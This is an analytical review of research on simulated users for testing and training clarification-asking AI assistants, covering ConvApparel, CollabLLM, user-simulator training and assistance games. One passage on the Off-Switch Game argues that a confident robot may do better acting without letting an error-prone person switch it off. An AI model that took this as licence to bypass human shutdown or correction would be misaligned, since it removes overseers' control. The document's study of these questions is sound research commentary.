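In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated users react to bad service as people do by having both talk to a helpful agent and a deliberately irritating one. The Google researchers hired 897 people to shop for clothes and shoes as if for themselves, and collected 4,146 conversations. Each request had an 80 percent chance of going to the helpful agent and otherwise went to the irritating one. After each conversation, participants reviewed it and ticked how they had felt at every turn.

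The unhelpful agent used a worse search system. It was also instructed to misread keywords slightly, ask at least one tangential question, return to questions the shopper had already answered, and add fun facts. In one conversation, a simulated shopper wanted comfortable black or grey sneakers. The agent asked whether the shopper had experience with ethylene vinyl acetate soles and mentioned that people used to call sneakers plimsolls.

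| Reported by people | Helpful agent | Unhelpful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Frustrated | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Confused | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Conversation felt natural | 0.59 | 0.49 |

The survey used tick-boxes, so these are presumably the shares of turns, or of whole conversations for the last row, in which people ticked each box. Frustration nearly tripled but was still uncommon, even with an agent designed to cause it. People were more likely to call conversations with the unhelpful agent too long, although those conversations ended slightly sooner, so a count of turns would have missed this complaint. The unhelpful agent's messages could be longer, which may partly explain it.

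The study doesn't isolate the effect of clarifying questions. The helpful agent's prompt didn't mention them, though the agent sometimes asked whether a product had caught the shopper's eye. The unhelpful agent's questions came with bad search results and trivia, and any of the three could have caused the frustration. A version with good search results and irrelevant questions would have been more informative about clarification.

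Meshi and colleagues built three simulated shoppers from Google's Gemini models and ran 300 conversations between each shopper and each agent. The first was prompted to role-play, with instructions that difficult questions would probably worsen its mood and that it could leave if it got too annoyed. The second was given three similar human conversations before each reply. The third was fine-tuned. To test how the second and third would react to an unfamiliar kind of agent, the researchers also built versions of them using only human conversations with the helpful agent, then had those versions talk to the unhelpful one.

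The role-playing simulator largely failed to adapt to the unhelpful agent. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a Google Research summary also called *ConvApparel*, describe it as unnaturally polite and patient. The other two simulators became noticeably more frustrated and rejected more recommendations, as people did.

The next table shows how much each simulator differed from people when both faced the unhelpful agent. The figures are Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics, which give the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A value of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

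| Behaviour per conversation | Role-playing simulator | Simulator shown human examples | Fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 |
| Accepted recommendations | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
| Rejected recommendations | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| Negative feedback | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.022 |

The fine-tuned simulator accepted recommendations almost exactly as often as people did, but even its conversation lengths were far from theirs. The role-playing simulator's conversation lengths barely overlapped with people's. The statistic doesn't show which stayed longer, though the description of the simulator as too patient suggests that it did. All three simulators came close to people on negative feedback, probably because both people and simulators rarely wrote any.

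It is harder to tell whether the simulated shoppers became as dissatisfied as people, since none of them filled in the survey. Instead, a language model read the conversations and estimated each shopper's feelings. When Meshi and colleagues compared these estimates with people's own reports, the estimates correctly showed that the helpful agent was more satisfying and less frustrating, but exaggerated the difference between the two agents.

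The exaggeration didn't affect the choice of the better agent here, because one agent was deliberately bad. It could matter a great deal when comparing two competent agents that differ by a question or two. The model's estimates were only weakly related to people's own reports, with rank correlations of 0.165 for satisfaction and 0.168 for frustration. Human readers did no better (0.155 and 0.12). The model's estimates were much closer to the human readers' estimates, with correlations of 0.579 and 0.485. So a developer who checks an automatic judge against outside readers can find good agreement even if both are wrong about how the user felt.

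### Patience as a setting

The developer of a simulation can decide how much questioning the simulated user will tolerate. Wang and Ai (2021), in *Controlling the Risk of Conversational Search via Reinforcement Learning*, set this tolerance in a simulation that used 3,762 support conversations from a Microsoft forum. At each turn, their agent either answers the user's query or asks a question. It chooses from 100 candidate answers and 100 candidate questions, and usually only one of each comes from the original conversation.

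The simulated user follows fixed rules and doesn't involve a language model. If the agent picks the question from the original conversation, the simulated user gives the real person's reply. It treats any other question as off-topic. After a set number of off-topic questions, it leaves and the agent scores nothing.

Wang and Ai compared simple policies with an agent that had learned to weigh the risk of asking. In training, the agent received up to 1 point for an answer, depending on how highly it ranked the right one. It gained 0.21 for a good question and lost 0.79 for a bad one. The table shows how often the user got the right answer.

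| Policy | Leaves after one bad question | Leaves after two | Leaves after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 74.8% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Ask once, then answer | 75.3% | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Weigh the risk each time | 77.8% | 78.8% | 82.0% |

With the least patient user, asking once was hardly better than answering immediately. The published figures are all consistent with a test set of 400 conversations, and if that was its size, the difference is two conversations. With the most patient user, asking once scored more than 7 points higher than answering immediately, and weighing the risk brought no further improvement.

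On a second measure, which gives partial credit when the right answer is near the top of the list, the better policy depends on the simulated user's patience. Answering immediately scored 0.840. Asking once scored 0.804 if the user left after one bad question and 0.849 if the user tolerated one, with the same agent and questions in both cases. Wang and Ai chose the levels of patience themselves and didn't measure how patient real users are, so the simulation can't show which policy would do better in practice.

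The rules also let only bad questions reduce the simulated user's patience, no matter how many good ones the agent asks. An agent that always asked two questions succeeded only about 1 percent of the time. Most of the forum conversations contained only one question, so the simulation counted almost any second question as off-topic, and the result isn't evidence that people hate being asked a second one. In a follow-up, *Simulating and Modeling the Risk of Conversational Search*, Wang and Ai (2022) note that too many questions can exhaust the patience of users who care more about speed than certainty about the answer.

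### What people did with poor questions

Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, tested how poor questions affect real users. In 241 sessions, 89 people searched the web for information on set topics. One group used an ordinary search page. The other group's page could also show a clarifying question above the results, with up to five answers to click. Participants could click an answer, type a new query or ignore the question.

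The researchers wrote the questions by hand and kept a question only if two experts and a group of pilot users agreed on its quality. For someone planning a trip to Bellevue, Washington, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" A middling one asked whether they meant Bellevue, Nebraska, and a poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

At the end, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and described the experience as helpful, unhelpful or neither. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

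| Questions shown | Satisfaction | Helpful / unhelpful | Average time | Relevant results found per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% / 50% | 67 seconds | 1.7 |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 22% / 70% | 69 seconds | 1.9 |
| Only middling ones | 3.63 | 50% / 33% | 56 seconds | 1.7 |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 72% / 12% | 90 seconds | 2.0 |
| One at every search, at least one of them poor | 3.17 | 52% / 38% | 102 seconds | 1.3 |
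| One at every search, at least one of them good | 3.32 | 62% / 28% | 109 seconds | 1.4 |

People who saw only good questions were the most satisfied, and those who saw only poor ones were the least satisfied. The percentages are consistent with about 25 sessions in the first group and 23 in the second. If those counts are right, the 0.65-point difference between the two groups is only just outside its margin of error. Their differences from the group that saw no questions are about half as large and could easily be due to chance.

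Participants who saw only poor questions found relevant results at least as quickly as those who saw none, but they were less satisfied. If the pattern is real, poor questions burden users in a way that measures of task performance can't detect.

Asking at every search seems to have been inefficient, even when some of the questions were good. But sessions with more searches have more chances to include each kind of question, and people search more when they are struggling. Some of the extra time may therefore come from harder searches rather than from the questions. The last two rows also overlap, because one session could include both poor and good questions.

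The order of the questions may also matter. Satisfaction averaged 3.04 when a good question followed a poor one and 3.33 when it followed another good one. Zou and colleagues conclude that a good question can partly make up for an earlier poor one. The ratings are consistent with this, but the sample is too small to establish it.

These results can't be used to calculate a level gap or an effect gap for Wang and Ai's simulation, because neither study tested both simulated users and people, and the agents, tasks and questions all differ. The human results are still relevant to one of the simulation's assumptions, because participants mostly ignored poor questions. They clicked an answer to about a quarter of the poor questions and nearly two thirds of the others. After a poor question, they answered 61 percent of later good questions and 12 percent of later poor ones.

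Both studies suggest that bad questions do harm, but the simulation may exaggerate how much. The simulated user can leave with nothing after a single bad question, whereas a person on a search page can scroll past it to the results. A chat agent that shows nothing until the user replies is closer to the simulation, so a question that is harmless on a search page might do harm there.

### Annoyance and fatigue

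People don't often put their annoyance into words. On the subset of 50 τ-bench tasks that Zhou and colleagues examined separately, real users and the simulated user, GPT-5-mini, both used words of frustration in 1.3 percent of turns.

The word count can miss signs of impatience, as one of the study's printed conversations shows. The agent had pulled up the wrong flight booking. The participant politely pointed this out, then answered a later request for confirmation with a bare "No", and after that wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. These replies seem impatient, but they contain no word such as "annoyed" or "ridiculous". When GPT-4o played the customer, it apologised for not knowing the right booking and asked for help finding it.

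*ConvApparel* comes closest to measuring annoyance in both real and simulated users, but the people reported their own frustration, while a language model inferred that of the simulated shoppers. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues asked people and models the same question about effort, but the models were rating conversations in which someone else had answered the agent's questions.

None of these studies measured fatigue with both simulated and real users. To do so, researchers would have to ask users about it at several points in a conversation, or record when they gave up and why. The 2020 product-search study by Zou, Kanoulas and Liu did record this, but it had no simulated users. Developers can program a simulated user to give up after a certain number of questions, but they still need real users to find out what that number should be.

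## Agents trained to ask by practising on simulated users

Testing an agent on an unrealistic simulated user can give a misleading score. Training on such a user also changes the agent to suit it. Developers rely on simulation more for training than for testing, because training takes far more conversations. Most papers on the subject call the agent an assistant.

### How the training works

Suh and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. One round has four steps:

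1. The simulated user receives a hidden intent, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely.
2. The simulated user writes a message, and the assistant answers it or asks a question. They continue until the conversation ends.
3. Two language models act as judges. They see the intent and the whole conversation, and each scores the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The reward is the average.
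4. After five conversations about the same intent, the training program makes the replies from the better ones more likely and those from the worse ones less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on how a conversation compares with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If five conversations score 4, 6, 6, 7 and 7, their advantages are about −1.8, 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.9. Each training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations and took three days on eight GPUs.

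This kind of reward favours a clarifying question only if it raises the score of the whole conversation. The method also gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Every User Says It All* that a turn asking for a missing date therefore gets as much credit as one repeating a failed search. Other developers reward questions more directly. *When and What to Ask* (2026), for example, describes a reward that credits targeted questions and penalises final answers given too early.

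### Habits that suit the training partner

Suppose an assistant learns to open every conversation with five questions in one message. If the simulated user answers all five in full sentences, the assistant gets everything it needs and the habit earns a high reward. A person might answer the first question in two words and ignore the rest, in which case the assistant has learned a habit that works only with the simulated user.

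This worry is realistic because of the instructions given to role-playing simulators. Suh and colleagues told theirs to start with vague demands and "Let the AI ask for clarification rather than providing everything upfront." The simulator in CollabLLM, a training method described below, had similar instructions and also had to provide the necessary information whenever the assistant asked for it. With users like these, asking is useful almost by design. The product-search study found that real users are less reliable.

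A poor simulator can also teach an assistant to ask too little. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question based on how much useful evidence the simulated answer gives a second, fixed model. The assistant asked for clarification on 87.3 percent of ambiguous queries when GPT-4o played the user in training, 85.6 percent with a 7-billion-parameter simulator, and 46.2 percent with a 3-billion-parameter one. All three simulators had the same information about the user's intent, but the smallest probably gave answers that contradicted it, so even good questions earned little reward.

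### CollabLLM's look-ahead reward

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, designed a reward for replies that pay off later in a conversation. Under a reward that scores only the next reply, a full answer based on a guess usually beats a question. CollabLLM instead continues the conversation from each candidate reply with a simulated user, for up to two more exchanges. It does this three times and averages the scores of the resulting conversations. Each conversation's score is

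score = task result − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + interactivity

Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write. The parameter λ sets how heavily the reward penalises length. The measure of the task result depends on the task. For coding, for example, it can be whether the final code works. A language model rates the interactivity.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the assistant can either guess what a program should do or ask. After the guess, one of the three simulated conversations ends with working code. They average 1,200 tokens and have an interactivity rating of 0.3. After the question, all three end with working code, with averages of 1,000 tokens and 0.7. If λ is 0.0005, the value Wu and colleagues used for coding, the rewards are

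guess: 0.33 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.03

question: 1 − 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2

About a third of the difference comes from the interactivity rating. Under the judge's instructions, only an assistant that asks all the relevant questions gets the top score. An assistant can therefore raise its reward by asking more questions even if the answers don't improve the result, although the length penalty limits this.

In one example from the paper, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words. In the first reply, the model silently decides to convert everything to lowercase and remove common words. In the second, it asks about such choices first. A judge that sees only the next reply prefers the first, but the look-ahead reward is much higher for the second.

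### CollabLLM's gains in simulation

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, using GPT-4o-mini to simulate the user. In the document task, the simulated user had a finished article and tried to get the assistant to write something like it. In the other tasks, it had a coding or maths problem.

They compared the trained assistant with the untrained model and with the same untrained model prompted to ask clarifying and follow-up questions. The table gives results for the variant trained on pairs of better and worse replies it had generated itself. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share.

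| Task | Measure (0–100) | Untrained | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | BLEU overlap with the target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents | Interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Code | Passed the tests | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Code | Interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths | Correct answers | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Maths | Interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

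Wu and colleagues summarise these results as gains of 18.5 percent in task performance and 46.3 percent in interactivity over the best baselines. These are relative increases, and the absolute task gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. Wu and colleagues report no significance tests, and with 200 maths problems and 600 coding problems, the margins of error are about 7 and 4 points if the runs are independent. The interactivity gain should be about 44 percent, because the maths part of the published figure compares against the untrained model instead of the better baseline.

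The gain in interactivity is far too large to be due to chance, but the training rewarded interactivity directly, so the modest task gains are better evidence that the questions were useful.

Wu and colleagues also checked how often the assistant asked for clarification, using ambiguous and unambiguous questions about short stories. The version trained on coding asked on 52.8 percent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3 percent for the untrained model. It also asked on 27.7 percent of the unambiguous ones, up from 9.6 percent. Training therefore roughly tripled both useful and unnecessary requests for clarification. Nobody answered these requests, so the test shows only when the assistant asked.

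### CollabLLM with 201 people

In the human study, 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. They had to exchange at least eight messages with it, and they rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

The headline result is that CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6 percent, but the paper doesn't say how it calculated this. The number matches a percentage-point difference in document ratings: 56.9 percent of participants rated the document "very good" with CollabLLM, compared with 39.3 percent with the untrained model. The share who rated it at least "good" hardly differed (91.4 and 88.5 percent).

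The percentages are consistent with 58 people using CollabLLM and 61 using the untrained model. If those counts are right, the margin of error on the 17.6-point difference is 17.7 points, so the result just misses the usual threshold for significance. The difference in engagement is clearer, with 63.8 percent of users finding CollabLLM highly engaging, compared with 42.6 percent for the untrained model.

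CollabLLM also reduced the time people spent by 10.4 percent compared with the untrained model and 15.6 percent compared with the prompted one. Conversations averaged 28.4 minutes, so the reduction compared with the untrained model is about 3 minutes. The study reports no significance test for time either. If individual times typically varied by 10 minutes around the average, the margin of error would be 3.6 minutes, which is larger than that reduction.

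The two time savings imply that people took about 6 percent longer with the model prompted to ask than with the untrained one. In the simulated document task, however, the prompted model used 12 percent fewer tokens. These results don't necessarily conflict, because tokens and minutes are different measures and the difference in people's times is small enough to be chance. Participants' comments do suggest a reason they might have taken longer with the prompted model. One complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

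### Changing only the simulator

Suh and colleagues tested whether a different simulator would produce a better assistant, which CollabLLM's human study can't show. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with different simulators and kept the judges and the training method the same.

Several tests compared the resulting assistants. In the first, each assistant talked to simulators it had trained with and to others it hadn't, and the judges used in training scored the conversations. In the second, each assistant wrote the next reply in 1,024 real conversations from the WildBench benchmark, and three other language models checked the replies against a list of requirements for each conversation.

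Finally, 283 people wrote the same kinds of text as in the CollabLLM study. Each saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns, and the conversation continued from whichever reply they preferred. The win rates in the table count a tie as half a win.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on role-playing simulator | Trained on fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' score with the role-playing simulator (0–100) | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
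| Judges' score with the fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Judges' score with a second fine-tuned simulator, new to both | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| WildBench requirements met | 51.1% | 53.6% | 61.5% |
| WildBench win rate against the untrained assistant | – | 55.4% ± 2.7 | 68.4% ± 2.6 |
| Win rate against the untrained assistant with people | – | 50.6% ± 4.2 | 58.1% ± 3.8 |

Testing only with the role-playing simulator would have suggested that the two trained assistants were equally good. But people preferred the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator 57.3 percent of the time (± 3.8). Tests with the fine-tuned simulators also ranked it first, by almost 10 points.

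But even tests with the fine-tuned simulators overestimated the benefit of training on the role-playing simulator. The assistant trained that way scored 12 points more than the untrained one in these tests, but there was no detectable difference with real users. The simulated users can't be the whole explanation, because the judges used in training also scored these conversations. Both trained assistants had learned what those judges rewarded over about 100,000 conversations. Participants often described the role-play-trained assistant as thorough but stiff and full of bullet points, a style that a language-model judge may rate more highly than people do.

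Changing the judge that rates an assistant's replies can also change what the assistant learns. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) train simulators to rate each of the assistant's replies before responding. Using these ratings as the reward produced competitive assistants and more than halved the computing needed for training. However, the simulators learned from ratings that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave after reading real conversations, and outside readers are often poor at judging how users felt.

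Suh and colleagues do not report how often any of their assistants asked questions. The participants' comments mostly concern style and relevance, so the fine-tuned simulator may have improved the assistant's writing without making it better at clarification. The side-by-side format may also have made participants less likely to choose questions, because someone comparing a question with a finished draft has to choose before seeing what the question would have led to.

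### What made the fine-tuned simulator better

The two simulators in the human study differed in how conversations began, as well as in fine-tuning. The role-playing simulator generated its own opening messages, while conversations with the fine-tuned one began with a real user's message. Suh and colleagues also trained assistants on two improved role-playing simulators, but people didn't test those assistants.

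| Simulator used in training | WildBench win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-playing | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, with real opening messages | 59.9% |
| Role-playing, with real opening messages and varied personas | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned, with real opening messages | 68.4% |

Real opening messages account for 4.5 of the 13 points between the first and last rows, or about a third. The personas added little, though they included an impatient user who might respond to a question with "just guess". The agent tested with people was trained on the weakest of the three role-playing simulators, and training on a better one might have produced a detectable gain.

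A larger role-playing model didn't help significantly. The assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter role-playing simulator, using real openings and personas, had a win rate of 63.3 percent. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator to the same size raised its assistant's win rate to 75.0 percent. Presumably a bigger model role-plays more fluently but still needs human data to learn how users write.

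Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant per simulator for each starting model, so some of the differences could come from luck in training. Bao and colleagues found a spread of 6.1 points in task success among three training runs with identical settings. But luck is unlikely to explain the ranking, because when Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, the simulators ranked in the same order on WildBench, with similar win rates.

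It's less clear that a simulator was necessary. The researchers also trained an assistant without one, by having it write the next reply in real WildChat conversations. On WildBench, this assistant did as well as the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3 percent of their comparisons (± 2.8). But WildBench gives it an advantage by using the same format as its training, and the scores can't reflect whether a question helps later in a conversation. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator scored 1 to 2 points higher, but nobody compared the two with real users.

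### Why one gain reached people and the other didn't

Training on a role-playing simulator can't by itself explain why people didn't prefer the resulting assistant, because CollabLLM also trained on one, and Suh and colleagues adapted most of that simulator's prompt for their own. The explanation must be some other difference between the studies, or chance.

| | CollabLLM | Role-play-trained assistant of Suh and colleagues |
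|---|---|---|
| Simulator | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
| What the simulator knew | A finished article or a specific problem | A short summary of an intent |
| Reward | Task result, length and interactivity, looking ahead from each reply | Helpfulness of the conversation |
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Training tasks | Documents, code and maths | Whatever WildChat users had asked for |
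| Human comparison | Separate ratings, about 60 people per assistant | Side-by-side choices, at least 90 people |

The reward is the most plausible cause. Suh and colleagues based their scoring instructions on a helpfulness prompt from the CollabLLM paper, the same one that gave the silent guess a higher score in the text-file example. They applied it to whole conversations, so a useful question could still raise the score, but the instructions didn't reward asking or penalise length. In simulated document writing, Wu and colleagues found that looking ahead produced better assistants than scoring only the next reply, but they didn't repeat that comparison with people.

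CollabLLM's training was also closer to its human test. The assistant practised writing documents with a simulated user who had a particular document in mind, and then helped people write documents. Wu and colleagues also made the participants more like the simulated user by asking them to answer the assistant's questions and to share their notes gradually instead of pasting them all at once. Ordinary users have no such instructions, so asking questions may help less outside the study.

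The starting models could matter too, because an 8-billion-parameter model may make better use of the answers to its questions than a 3-billion-parameter one. Neither study tested assistants of different sizes with real users.

The two results may not conflict. If a "very good" document counts as a win over one with a lower rating, and all other pairs count as ties, CollabLLM's 17.6-point advantage becomes a win rate of 58.8 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 50 to about 68. This interval overlaps the one for the role-play-trained assistant. The two methods could therefore have had the same small benefit, with CollabLLM's study overestimating it and the other underestimating it.

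To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train the same model with each reward on each kind of simulator, and have people test all four assistants in the same way. They should also count the questions each assistant asks.

### CollabBench's talkative teammates

*CollabBench* (2026) includes a small human test in a different setting. An agent and a simulated player with an assigned personality work together in household and cooking games. The agent's reward combines the game's result with points for sending messages and for how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic a language model judges its behaviour to be. The reward therefore encourages communication in general, not just questions.

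In simulation, training Qwen2.5-7B this way improved game results by an average of 19.5 percent and the ratings by 24.4 percent. DeepSeek-V3.1 both played the teammate and gave the ratings. When the researchers rewarded only the game result, the agent became efficient but gradually stopped communicating.

Fifteen people then played a household game with the untrained agent, the fully trained one and the one trained only on results. Both trained agents finished in significantly fewer steps than the untrained one. Participants rated the fully trained agent highest for helpfulness, trust and empathy, but called the one trained only on results efficient but cold.

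The results thus improved with real people too, though not necessarily by as much. The study had only 15 participants, whose average age was under 22, so it is weak evidence of how large the improvements would be for other users. It also doesn't show whether the agent asked better questions or was simply friendlier.

### Practice with users who leave things out

If role-playing simulators are too helpful, one remedy is to train assistants on less informative ones. Bao and colleagues tried this by randomly replacing up to 40 percent of the sentences in a simulated user's replies with "[inaudible]". They trained small Qwen3.5 models on shop tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and on travel and restaurant bookings from the ToolWOZ benchmark.

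Every assistant succeeded less often when sentences were missing from the replies, and training on incomplete replies didn't reliably help. On the booking tasks, a 4-billion-parameter assistant trained on complete replies succeeded 85.5 percent of the time with complete replies and 74.6 percent with 40 percent of the sentences missing. An assistant trained with 40 percent of the sentences missing had almost the same success rates, 85.9 and 74.8 percent. On the shop tasks, the second assistant did worse than the first with complete replies (47.1 against 53.9 percent) and no better with incomplete ones.

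Asking more often did not help either. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made assistants ask five times as often after a turn with missing sentences. Success rose by 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 points for the one trained on complete replies. The assistants were poor at recognising what they lacked: they marked about half of the details they had already received as missing. A single request at the right point recovered far more than asking after every gap.

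Bao and colleagues therefore had the assistant write down, before each turn, what the task required, what was still missing and how it was trying to find out. The training program could then compare turns from different conversations that had reached the same situation, and give useful questions more credit than useless ones. With 40 percent of sentences missing, the method raised success on the booking tasks from 72.0 to 76.8 percent for a 2-billion-parameter assistant and from 74.8 to 81.5 percent for the larger one. The first gain, 4.8 points, is smaller than the 6.1-point spread between identical runs, and the second, 6.7 points, is only slightly larger, so more training runs are needed to confirm that the method helps.

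It also needs a test with people, because all the users in the study were simulated. When details are removed at random, the simulated user still knows them and can supply them when asked. People more often leave out a detail because they don't know it or don't realise it matters, and an assistant may need to ask a different question to get it.

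## Assistance games and robots that query people

The assistants in the training studies learned to ask questions because doing so raised their scores with a particular simulated user. Researchers who study assistance games instead assume the machine is uncertain about what the person wants, and work out when that makes it worth asking or letting the person decide. Much of this research involves robots and simple games, and a few studies have tested the same method with both simulated and real people.

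### Why an unsure machine gains by deferring

Suppose a robot is clearing a desk and finds a pile of papers. It can throw them out at once, or show them to the owner and wait for a yes or no. In this invented example, the robot gives the papers a 70 percent chance of being rubbish. Throwing out rubbish scores 10, throwing out papers the owner wanted scores −10, and leaving the pile alone scores 0. The average scores are

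throw out at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

wait for an owner who is always right: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The 3-point gain comes entirely from the piles the owner rescues. Real owners sometimes glance at the wrong page or say yes without looking. If the owner makes the right decision with probability r, waiting scores 0.7 × r × 10 − 0.3 × (1 − r) × 10, or 10r − 3.

| Owner is right | Score for waiting | Gain over throwing out at once |
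|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 2 |
| 80% | 5 | 1 |
| 70% | 4 | 0 |
| 60% | 3 | −1 |

When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, and the robot's confidence p is at least one half, the general rule is

gain from deferring = stake × (r − p)

The robot should therefore wait only if the owner is right more often than the robot's own guess would be. If the owner erred as often as people did in one condition of the product-search study (17.3 percent of answers), the gain would fall from 3 points to 1.3. Counting the owner's time would reduce it further.

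Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved a more general version in *The Off-Switch Game*. Their robot can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the person always chooses what is best for them, letting them decide is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If the person makes mistakes, a confident robot may do better by acting without waiting for their decision. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

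Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Their simulated person allows an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 10, this person allows an action worth 10 points 73 percent of the time and one worth 50 points 99 percent of the time. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², then

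gain from deferring = σ² × sensitivity − |μ| × chance of a correction

Sensitivity is how much more likely the person is to allow the action when its value rises by one point, averaged over the robot's belief. A correction means the person overrules the robot's best guess. Someone who presses the switch at random has a sensitivity of zero, so deferring to them can't help.

According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot has a stronger incentive to wait when it is more uncertain, but too much uncertainty makes it too inefficient to help anyone.

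### A robot that asks "this one?"

Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, in *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, tested this trade-off with a robot that hands people objects. The person asks for an object by speaking and pointing. The robot estimates the probability that each object on the table is the one requested, and it can pick one up, wait, or point at one and ask "this one?" It plans two steps ahead, scoring 10 for the right object, −12.5 for the wrong one, −6 for a question and −1 for waiting.

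Suppose two identical markers are equally likely to be the right one. Under these scores, picking one at random earns −1.25 points on average, while asking one question and following the answer earns an average of 22.5r − 18.5, where r is again the chance that the answer is right. Asking is therefore better than guessing only if r is above about 77 percent. Whitney and colleagues programmed the robot to expect the right "yes" or "no" 99 percent of the time, which makes asking worth 5.0 points more than guessing. At 90 percent, the difference is 3.0 points.

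Sixteen people each made 54 requests, 18 with each of three robots: one that never asked questions, one that always asked at least once and kept asking until it was 95 percent sure, and the one that asked only when its plan favoured a question. The six objects were two bowls, two markers and two spoons. For half the participants the objects were far apart, so pointing was clear, and for the other half they were close together and further from the person.

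| Robot that asked selectively, compared with | Objects close together | Objects far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Never asking: accuracy | 11.1 points higher | No significant difference |
| Never asking: time | 0.59 seconds slower, not significant | No significant difference |
| Always asking: accuracy | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Always asking: time | 1.05 seconds faster | 3.28 seconds faster |

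Asking when unsure was clearly useful in this sample, but the significance tests probably overstate how certain we can be that the result holds for other people. With eight participants per layout, the test Whitney and colleagues used can't produce a p-value below 0.004 from one average per person, yet they report values as low as 4 × 10⁻²². They must have compared individual requests, treating the 18 from each person as independent.

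Constant questions did not produce the highest accuracy with the crowded table, contrary to the researchers' expectations, because the speech recogniser repeatedly mistook "yes" for "hand" and every extra question created another chance for that error. The simulated person used for planning would not have revealed this problem, because it answers with the 99 percent reliability that the robot was programmed to assume. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, but any agent that misreads answers more often than its designers assume will ask too many questions.

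Questions can also show the person that the robot needs more information, a benefit that the scores don't include. The robot that never asked sometimes waited for more information without the person realising that it needed any.

Whitney and colleagues tuned the robot using simulated trials and a small pilot study, but published results only for people. They don't report how many questions each robot asked. Their study is good evidence that selective asking helps with real users, but it can't show whether a simulation would have predicted the size of the benefit.

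### Questions that people can answer

What a robot asks matters as well as whether it asks. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studied a robot that learns someone's preferences by showing two possible movements and asking which is better. Volume removal, an established method, selects questions that would eliminate as many candidate preferences as possible. For a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with candidate speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second, this method might compare 4.9 with 5.1. The answer would halve the range, but hardly anyone could see the difference between the two speeds.

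The alternative is to choose the question with the largest information gain:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty about the answer

If a question offers two nearly identical options, the robot can't predict the answer, which counts as 1 bit of uncertainty, but the person is just as unsure which to choose, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If half of the candidate preferences clearly favor one option and half clearly favor the other, the robot is still unsure but the person isn't, so the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Volume removal gives both questions the same score. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a choice between two identical movements is even among the best possible questions under volume removal, and that the method works in practice only because the search for a question usually stops before finding such a choice.

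The study compared the two methods with 100 simulated users on four tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets. Then 15 people tested the methods on the driving and tossing tasks, and 12 tested them on a reaching task with a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them, and rated how easy it was to choose on a 7-point scale.

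| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot learned | Information gain came closer to the true preferences with the same number of questions, in all four tasks | Preferred the behaviour learned through information gain, in both tasks where they compared the results |
| Difficulty of the questions | Fewer wrong answers with information gain | Information gain rated easier in all three tasks |
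| Number of questions | Robot could stop when questions were no longer worthwhile | Fixed at 15 per method |

Information gain therefore kept its advantage with people. The size of that advantage can't be compared between simulated and real users, because a simulated user's true preferences are known exactly, while a person can only judge the resulting behaviour. The people also answered a fixed number of questions, so the study doesn't show how many each method would have needed with them.

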